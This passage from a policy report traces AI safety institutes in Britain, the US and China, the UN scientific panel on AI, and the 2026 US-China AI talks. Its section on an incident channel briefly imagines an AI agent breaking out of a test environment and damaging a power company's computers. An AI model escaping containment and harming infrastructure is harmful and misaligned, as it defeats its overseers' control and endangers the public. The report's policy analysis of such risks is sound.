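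His prior standing in California explains his appointment and some of the influence that followed. A panel led only by computer scientists would probably have found it harder to persuade both the governor who had vetoed a bill and the senator who had written it.

### New names and departing directors

The two earliest institutes were both renamed within two years. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kelly left the American institute that month, shortly after President Trump took office, and soon joined Anthropic. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singer and colleagues, writing that month, considered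 its future uncertain.

The American centre survived within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. It published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and in 2026 it began a programme of standards for AI agents. It advises and tests but does not regulate. Its formal powers were always slight, so the change of name mattered more for the subjects its staff could expect the department to support. The international network also dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

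At Britain's AI Security Institute, the staff changed more than the organisation did. Ilott was promoted to a senior post in the technology ministry in 2025, and Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as another step away from safety and towards defence. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder who had helped set up the institute, took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The institute now describes Irving and Gal as former staff.

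Several people gained influence when they left the institute's top jobs or took on other posts alongside them. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that Leung would divide her time between the institute and the prime minister's office. In September 2026 she also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ilott leads that taskforce from a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). For a signatory who wanted to change British policy in late 2026, knowing Leung and Ilott would probably be more useful than a seat on the institute's board.

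The institute was still operating at the end of November 2026, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that it cannot legally compel companies to hand over models, and that its access, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has come under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

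People with a position outside government have kept their official posts longer. Lam was still running the Singapore institute in April 2025, nearly three years after the centre's launch, and could return to a university chair if the ministry closed it. Bengio has kept his seat on the British body's advisory board through two changes of name and a change of governing party.

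## China's AI safety institute and the people who built it, 2021 to 2026

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes has no publicly known full-time posts. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in Paris in February 2025, is a network of eight existing organisations, and the people who speak for it keep their jobs elsewhere. In a Carnegie Endowment study of its origins, Singer and colleagues named Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi as people who helped build it.

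All four have signed IDAIS statements, so no other national institute has such close ties to the dialogues. The dialogues probably gave them foreign contacts and a shared argument for creating such a body. But Xue, Fu and Zeng had worked for or advised the government for years before the first meeting, and the state seems to have wanted the association mainly for talking to foreigners.

### The four builders

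Fu Ying was a diplomat for most of her career. She served as ambassador to Britain and then as vice foreign minister, which made her one of the highest-ranking women in the ministry's history. She now leads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running talks on AI with American think tanks. In 2019, four years before IDAIS began, she led work on a published set of principles for AI, one of which was that it should be safe and controllable.

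Xue Lan is a public policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and its Schwarzman Scholars programme, a master's course that takes about 80 per cent of its students from abroad. In 2021 the science ministry's committee on AI governance, which Xue chaired and Zeng belonged to, published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. One of the norms is to ensure that AI is always under human control.

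Chinese leaders still use almost the same words, as Premier Li Qiang did in July 2025 and President Xi Jinping did in July 2026. If Xue and Zeng influenced this official language, they could have done so through the committee, two years before the first dialogue. But the idea was not theirs alone, since "controllable" has long been a standard word in Chinese AI policy.

Yao has the fewest known ties to policy work before October 2023. He was born in Shanghai, grew up in Taiwan, studied in the United States and took Chinese citizenship after moving back to China. His authority comes from his Turing Award and from the Yao Class, a Tsinghua undergraduate course that has supplied some of China's leading AI start-ups. Xi sent him a public letter in 2024, after the dialogues had begun, but it praised his scientific work. That July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event,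 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

Zeng had the most experience on international AI committees, including those of UNESCO and the UN. He was also the only one of the four who had set up his own safety institute and national network before CnAISDA existed.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Until 2023 the Chinese government worried mainly about the content AI systems might show the public, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI dealt mostly with that. The government softened the generative AI rules between the draft and the final version because it wanted economic growth after the pandemic.

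In November 2023 a vice minister of science led the Chinese delegation to Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues think these announcements gave Chinese experts a model and a motive for their own institute. Yao and Zeng had signed a call for a global network of safety institutions weeks earlier, at the first IDAIS meeting. But Chinese scientists who knew nothing of IDAIS could have drawn the same conclusion from the summit.

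The evidence that dialogue participants pressed for an institute comes from the summer of 2024. In June, Max Tegmark, who had signed the first IDAIS statement, spoke on a panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, which is also closely involved in IDAIS, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Several Chinese panellists responded by welcoming the idea of a Chinese institute. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reported that in July Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly called for one so that China could join the growing network. Yao and Zhang were two of the four IDAIS conveners, and the institute appeared seven months after their call.

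The Communist Party's leaders met the same month for the Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for the next five years. Their decision included the goal of setting up a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, asking for research on the safety of frontier and general-purpose models. Some people in the field took these statements as a sign that the leadership would approve an institute, though the decision did not mention one.

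Several groups wanted to become that institute. Shanghai set up a body in July and Beijing followed in September. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, headed by Zeng, shortened its name to Beijing-AISI and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide presenting a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of a safety institute.

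The name on the slide is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA took five months later. A website with the same Chinese name was online by September 2024, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The site did not name any people or organisations behind it. Zeng may have heard early about an official plan, or the founders of CnAISDA may have taken over a name that he was using. He did not end up in charge. CnAISDA's member list includes his employer, the Institute of Automation, but not Beijing-AISI.

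In November 2024 Elmgren and Guest suggested why the government had been slow to found an AI safety institute. They thought that institutions were competing for control, and that Chinese leaders may not have wanted to follow a trend that Britain and America had started. The leaders also risked embarrassment if they founded an institute and the international network then refused to admit it. The network met in San Francisco that month with ten members. China was not a member, although some Chinese experts attended sessions. Elmgren and Guest thought that China might eventually combine existing bodies into a consortium, and that Yao would be a natural choice to lead it. China did form such a consortium, and Yao became one of its most prominent figures, though nobody has announced a director.

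CnAISDA held its first event on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue chaired it, and Yao and Tegmark spoke, according to the organisers' report, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2025). Fu Ying described CnAISDA to foreign audiences as the equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes, at another summit event and in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper.

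### What CnAISDA is

The association links universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks under the industry ministry. Most members have some connection to the four builders or to AI safety work.

| Member | Relevance to AI safety or the dialogues |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Employer of Yao, Xue and Fu; CnAISDA uses its address and telephone number |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Headed by Yao; helped to organise the Paris launch |
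| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Employer of Zeng |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Closely involved in IDAIS |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Builds and tests advanced models |
| Peking University | Has a laboratory that works on keeping AI in line with human values |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Tests models, helps to set standards and advises the industry ministry |
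| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Supports industry bodies, with little previous work on AI safety |

CCID's inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industrial development alongside members who care more about safety. By including so many institutions, the government also avoided choosing among the rivals of 2024.

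When the Carnegie study came out in June 2025, CnAISDA had no known staff, research team or budget of its own, while the British institute had about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for readers abroad. The institute was so little known that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, dates its founding to June 2025, the month of the study.

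The association's tie to the state is also unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support without naming the department. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps to address two audiences, since the Chinese leadership regularly speaks of balancing the two goals.

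At the launch the association presented a document with six proposals. The association wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, with the safety institutes sharing good practice. It also called for scientific agreement on red lines and for countries to invest more in safety research. In the English version, countries would set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes only early warning about such systems.

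This is closer to the IDAIS statements than anything in the UN advisory body's final report. The Beijing statement a year earlier had been about red lines. The French and Indian institutes also began in early 2025, but their announcements did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. China could have said as little if it had only wanted to take part in the Paris summit. However, the document omits the most demanding proposals from the dialogues, such as compulsory registration, and it does not bind any Chinese company.

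Fu also disagreed with Bengio in public. Bengio had warned that releasing powerful models for anyone to download could be catastrophic. Fu argued in her newspaper article that open models, though easier to misuse, let more people find their faults. Chinese companies are among the leading makers of open models, so she was defending a national interest as well as a technical opinion. The launch document calls for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which would be hard once people had downloaded them.

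### The Carnegie study's two readings

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents, which let them describe the rumours and rival bids of late 2024 that official announcements leave out. But people who helped found an institution tend to remember their own part best, and arguments within ministries leave few public traces. The researchers were also close to their subject. Guest had helped write the 2023 manual for organisers of dialogues, and people from Carnegie attended the Paris launch. This gave them access, but may have made them more inclined to think that informal exchange works.

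Singer and colleagues interpret CnAISDA in two ways and accept both. The first is that it is a victory for policy entrepreneurs, a small group of Chinese experts who took ideas from foreign summits, statements and colleagues and adapted them to suit the government. Safety ideas thus spread from one political system to another without a treaty. The second is that the association is a "passport" to international conversations for a government that mainly wants AI to produce economic growth. They think the desire to take part in global talks probably accounts for most of the official support.

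The two readings are compatible, since the experts may have proposed something that the government wanted for its own reasons. They differ on what would have happened without the four. China had attended every summit but was then outside the network of institutes, so it would probably have created some counterpart by 2025 or soon after. But a different group could have shaped it differently. The Cyberspace Administration, which censors the internet and also regulates AI, has far more power than Tsinghua, but Elmgren and Guest considered it poorly suited to international work. A counterpart under its control would probably have written less about existential risk.

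The four were useful to the government partly because foreigners already knew and trusted them, and the dialogues must have helped with that. Anyone representing China among AI safety institutes needed to know the people who ran or advised those institutes.

Singer and colleagues were less convincing when they suggested that the group might be influencing China's top leaders. Their evidence was an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, at which Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks from AI and proposed systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation, points out that the expert who briefed the meeting was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Zheng was not one of the four and had not previously spoken in public about the safety of advanced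 AI. The four may have reached the leadership in other ways, but the Politburo meeting is weak evidence of their influence.

### The World AI Conferences of 2025 and 2026

The study suggested that the World AI Conference of July 2025 would be an early sign of how much weight CnAISDA carried. The association did well there, running a three-hour plenary session that was the first at the conference to focus on safety. The speakers included Yao, Xue, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, told the audience that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

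IDAIS had met in Shanghai earlier that week. Yao, Xue and Fu signed its statement, and Yao, Hinton and Bengio then spoke at the conference. The association could therefore present two of the world's best-known AI scientists at a Chinese state event without inviting them from scratch, and the dialogue gained an audience of Chinese officials.

The plenary's main product was a revised set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese AI companies. Members of CnAISDA launched it in the association's name, but CAICT led the work, and an industry alliance linked to CAICT had published the original in December 2024 with 17 signatories. The new version added a promise to take part in international dialogue, widened the commitment on frontier risks without defining them, and dropped an earlier mention of AI agents. Concordia AI counted five new signatories and described companies' published accounts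 of what they were doing as fairly generic.

The three Carnegie researchers wrote about the subject again that autumn in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers. They pointed out that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, was missing from the second round of commitments, and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar promises at Seoul had kept them. CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own and had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks. The researchers called it an "engagement platform" rather than the supervision system the Third Plenum had promised.

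Xi gave the opening speech in July 2026, his first at the conference. He called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that she knew of no earlier speech in which he had used the phrase about AI in particular. Zeng had raised such dangers at the UN three years earlier.

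In the same collection of articles, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offers an alternative to crediting the four. Lu thinks that Chinese leaders cared little about the safety of the underlying models while these lagged behind American ones, but that as Chinese models caught up, the leaders had more reason to show foreign customers and governments that they shared their concerns. Arcesati doubts that Xi had in mind what safety researchers mean by loss of control, since Chinese officials also use "control" for censorship and cybersecurity.

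*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two visitors' differing views of how far official thinking has changed. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese laboratories, called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information, and that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Both may be right about the people they met. If Graylin is right, the four have influenced speeches more than they have influenced the officials who write and enforce the rules.

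Going by its published programme, CnAISDA had a smaller part in 2026. On the evening of 18 July it held a closed meeting on testing, standards and cooperation, with more than 70 participants. They included members of British, American, Singaporean and Indian delegations, according to the organisers' account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University, 2026). A closed meeting may be better than a plenary for technical work. Still, the organisers describe the association's purpose as they did in Paris, as representing China in exchanges with other countries' institutes.

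The government has also found other ways into global AI politics. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. No major Western democracy signed. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see the organisation as part of an effort to build an alternative set of institutions. China now has its own organisation to lead and official talks with Washington, so it relies less on the safety institute for access than it did in February 2025.

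### Testing work

CnAISDA's members have done much more testing than the association itself. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines for dangers such as self-replication and cyberattacks, and a report on 18 models tested against it. The laboratory used software from the British institute. Anyone can download that software, so the method could spread to China without anyone being appointed to an official post.

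Tsinghua has its own programme, and Yao presented its safety benchmarks and automated testing work at the 2026 meeting. Zeng's Beijing institute has developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks. Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the technical tools while the groups in Beijing decide which risks matter and how to govern them. Zeng has therefore kept a distinct role, although his institute did not become the national one.

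CAICT seems to have the most regular contact with companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it has invited Chinese firms to register for a new round of assessments. In Geneva in July 2026, it launched an international initiative under its own name to pool testing resources, although dealing with foreign institutions is CnAISDA's main job.

The members also disagree about what matters most. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely in the near term. Yao told the 2026 meeting that loss of control was one of the three main categories of risk. The network can include both views but cannot easily turn either into policy.

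No member of the institute is known to have the legal power to inspect a company's model before release. Triolo makes this point about the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds models that compete with those it might evaluate. The British institute also lacks this power, but it does not sell models.

### New posts since Paris

None of the four people who built the institute received the most relevant new posts, which were in the leadership of a national group for AI safety standards. The group began work in 2026 under TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of the vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the police ministry.

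CnAISDA's website lists Zhou and Wei among its leaders, and Zhou had attended the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, about eight months before the group first met. This order fits the view that a participant carried ideas from the dialogue into official work. At that first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and work towards international recognition of test results, both of which dialogue participants would support. But Zhou already ran one of the country's main state-backed laboratories and had argued since 2024 that safety should advance at the same pace as capability. The government had good reason to choose the head of a testing laboratory for a job about standards.

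Yao gained a different kind of post. In July 2026 he chaired the World AI Conference's new academic conference, which accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global AI arena* (2026). The organisers wanted to raise China's standing in research, and Yao, a Turing Award winner, was the obvious choice.

More powerful parts of the state have also taken up AI safety. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Headlines that month in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and that TC260 had issued a third version of its safety framework. However, CNA's *How China is preparing for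 the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. If the four builders helped persuade any of these officials, they did so privately, as Velikhov did with Gorbachev.

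## The UN scientific panel and the official US-China talks, 2026

Participants in the unofficial dialogues had two new opportunities for official work in 2026. In February the UN scientific panel on AI began a three-year term with 40 members. Bengio co-chairs the panel, which advises governments but cannot commit them to anything. In September the US and China held their first official talks on AI in more than two years. Trade negotiators led the talks, and none of the publicly named delegates has signed an IDAIS statement.

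### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, eleven months after the UN advisory body recommended one. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments are to discuss the panel's findings. Guterres opened a call for candidates in October and put forward 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, Guterres said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

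Guterres had appointed the advisory body himself, but the General Assembly had to approve the list of panel members, so any government could object to it. The United States did. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the US against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American diplomats argued that it was not the UN's role to dictate how countries govern AI. Two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still joined the panel, much as Americans had worked on the 2026 Report without the US government's support.

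### Who sits on the panel

Bengio is the only IDAIS signatory among the panel's 40 members. The members elect two co-chairs, and the resolution requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio was the best-known scientist on the list and had chaired the Report for more than two years, so his election can be explained without the dialogues. His entry in the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists his Turing Award, his citations and the two organisations he founded, but not IDAIS or the Report.

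At least five members had worked on the Report.

| Panel member | Country | Earlier role in the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Chair |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India | Government nominee on the expert panel |
| Teresa Ludermir | Brazil | Senior adviser |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Senior adviser |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Writer |

Five of the panel's members therefore also worked on the Report, and one took part in IDAIS. Experience on the Report may have helped the other four, or the UN may have wanted the same kind of professor that Bengio and the governments had wanted. Heidari teaches in the United States but sits on the panel as an Iranian, which shows how much nationality mattered in choosing the members. The 40 come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country.

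No member of the UN advisory body joined the panel, which is some evidence against the view that one post leads to the next. Zeng's service at UNESCO and the WHO does seem to have helped him join the advisory body. The UN already knew all 39 members of that body, several of them AI researchers, but perhaps officials wanted new people, or few of the 39 applied.

China's two members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian, neither of whom has signed an IDAIS statement. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a large research institute in Hangzhou, since 2023. Song's UN biography describes an expert who connects technical innovation with policy-making and "industrial transformation". Their foreign contacts would have made all four people who built CnAISDA plausible candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the four applied or whom Beijing supported, but the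 result suggests that experience in safety dialogues gave Chinese candidates no great advantage in 2026.

The panel's work resembles the Report's. Its members summarise existing research every year and may not prescribe policy, and the resolution confines them to civilian uses of AI. They were due to present their first annual report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. That gave them about five months, less than Bengio's team had for the interim edition of the Report. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says governments will receive all the panel's reports at the Dialogue.

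Bengio also has less control over the panel's work than over the Report, where he decides the wording. He shares the chair with Ressa, whose main concerns are press freedom and the integrity of information, and few of the other members are known for work on loss of control over AI. To bring the dialogues' concerns into a UN document, he would have to persuade people who mostly work on other subjects.

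### From Geneva to New York

The US and China had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. Ryan Hass, a former White House China official, called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The talks did not continue, though in November that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

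Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to try official AI talks again. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks started after 18 weeks.

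| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Named participants | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Beijing summit | Trump, Xi | Agreement to hold official talks |
| 20 September | Trade consultations, New York | He Lifeng; Bessent, Jamieson Greer | First session on AI |
| 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to Washington | Trump, Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 6 November | Video call on trade | He; Bessent, Greer | None mentioned in the Chinese account |
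| 19 November | Summit in Shenzhen | Trump, Xi | Agreement, according to Bessent, on human involvement in military decisions |

The session in New York was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of China's economic relations with the US, led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with Greer, the trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in its last sentence. Lü Ningsi (2026), a commentator for the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television, said the whole meeting lasted about eight hours and thought the Americans had proposed the talks on AI and a system of alerts. The Americans had also kept export controls on advanced chips off the AI agenda.

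A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Diplomats had held the earlier round in Geneva, so the talks were a first only for the trade channel. Responsibility had passed from security negotiators to tariff negotiators, and the ministry planned to keep the follow-up in the same channel.

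### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

A few days later Trump and Xi made the talks regular. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a White House fact sheet had announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, not for the systems beyond human ability that Zeng had warned the Security Council about. The White House stated that the two leaders had agreed on the term, but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". Both governments promised another round in November and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

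They have not explained what counts as an incident. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a test environment and damages a power company's computers in Guangdong. Chinese officials might take it for an attack unless someone in Washington warns them, and the channel is meant for such cases. But the Americans would need to know that the agent had caused the damage, decide it was serious enough to report, and find someone in Beijing who would answer. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, points out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Beijing may not answer. When a Chinese balloon crossed the US in 2023, the defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an existing hotline, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

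On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's September summary had been less specific. A week later the governments still had not announced a date, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel.

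Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent told an interviewer afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's account is vaguer. In it, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but the account includes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government seems to have reported a separate November round by the start of December, so the summit may have taken its place. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

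### Negotiators without scientists

Bessent, Greer and He are the only delegates whose names are public. Their staff must have included people who know more about AI than they do. Scientists from the dialogues may have briefed the delegations, as signatories had briefed officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no report places any of these scientists at the talks.

The trade teams got the job because they were already meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the talks opened, expected Bessent to be important because Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations from which the AI dialogue grew. It also warned that his small staff would struggle to coordinate everyone who wanted to take part. Its main argument is that, in both countries, the people who can test advanced models are not the people with the authority to make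 decisions.

Most of the testing expertise in the US is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic, a company then in dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former science official at the Energy Department, replaced him. Burns had not reached the post through the dialogues, but his case supports the explanation that appointments serve governments, because the people who controlled the post rejected him for the same experience that qualified him to judge advanced models.

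According to the Asia Society briefing, CnAISDA is one of several Chinese bodies with an interest in the subject, and none clearly has the authority to evaluate the most advanced models. In the talks with Washington, the Chinese government was represented by a vice premier, who did not need the "passport" that Singer and colleagues saw in CnAISDA.

The official agenda and April's IDAIS statement from London both cover testing models for dangerous abilities. The statement's signatories also proposed a legal compact on delayed release, which neither government has mentioned. In June, however, Trump signed an executive order whose provisions, like the compact's, depend on a model's cyber capability. American agencies will set a secret benchmark, and developers whose models pass it are encouraged to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

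The London statement closely resembles the president's order and came before it, so it could have influenced the order. But the order is voluntary and purely American, and the White House's cyber office had a large part in drafting it. In the spring before both texts, Anthropic had also held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. That decision could have prompted the signatories' proposal and the president's order independently.

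### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

IDAIS is one of many unofficial channels between the two countries. Concordia AI has counted 12 between China and the West. The one closest in subject to the official talks is run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), it began in October 2019, four years before the first IDAIS meeting.

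The dialogue covers AI and national security, and many of its American members are former officials. Hass handled China policy in President Obama's White House and helped run Xi's 2015 state visit. R. David Edelman worked on technology policy in the same White House and sat for years on a UN group of government experts on cybersecurity. Colin Kahl, who spoke at the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, was under secretary of defense for policy until 2023. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) wrongly calls him a former deputy secretary.

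These people went from government to track II, as Harold Saunders did in the Middle East and unlike Wiesner or von Hippel. Their official experience explains their place in the dialogue, not the other way around. The dialogue could still help them return to office under a later president, but that effect would be hard to distinguish from the usual movement of people between Washington's think tanks and government. Chhabra, who led the American side in Geneva, had been a fellow at Brookings, but that is not evidence that he took part in its talks with Tsinghua.

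Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast in which Hass interviews Edelman, presents the organisers' case for the dialogue. Its summary states that the dialogue has explored new issues "before governments have fully developed their positions". Edelman says this could be useful because officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each question, and because they can deny any connection with an unofficial proposal that goes wrong. He admits that a track II meeting can never claim better access than an official one, but hopes that it contributes better ideas.

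The dates partly support the claim. The dialogue began three years before the Pentagon publicly committed, in 2022, to keeping a human in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and five years before Biden and Xi agreed on the principle. The claim is weaker on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon had published its policy in 2012. Early discussion also doesn't show that the dialogue supplied the answer officials adopted. To show that, its members would need to produce a paper from before 2022 with the wording that officials later used, and testimony from an official who had read it.

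The two rounds of dialogue before the official talks dealt with how to define and classify AI risks. In Dubai, more than 30 participants worked through scenarios to sort the risks into tiers, and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". In Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants returned to these questions and added misuse by non-state actors, according to CISS (2026). Three months later, Bessent gave non-state actors as the reason for official talks. The idea was already common in Washington, so he need not have got it from Munich, but officials who had followed the dialogue would have known that the Chinese side was willing to discuss it.

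Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, came closest to predicting the result. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed four narrower steps: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, work on shared terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. By November the governments had agreed on a channel for incidents, and Bessent expected an exchange on evaluation. They had not announced joint exercises or work on shared terms.

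This is suggestive, but hotlines have been a standard remedy since the Cuban missile crisis, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also proposed incident reporting that week. If Lü is right that the Americans suggested the alert system, a Chinese scholar is an unlikely source for it, though one of Xiao's American colleagues could have passed it on. As far as is known, Xiao has not joined the official talks. Xiao and Edelman spoke about the unofficial ones at a UN conference in Geneva in the summer. An adviser can influence an agenda without ever holding a post, as Velikhov did, but outsiders have much less evidence of Xiao's influence than of Velikhov's.

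### A poll of negotiators and dialogue participants

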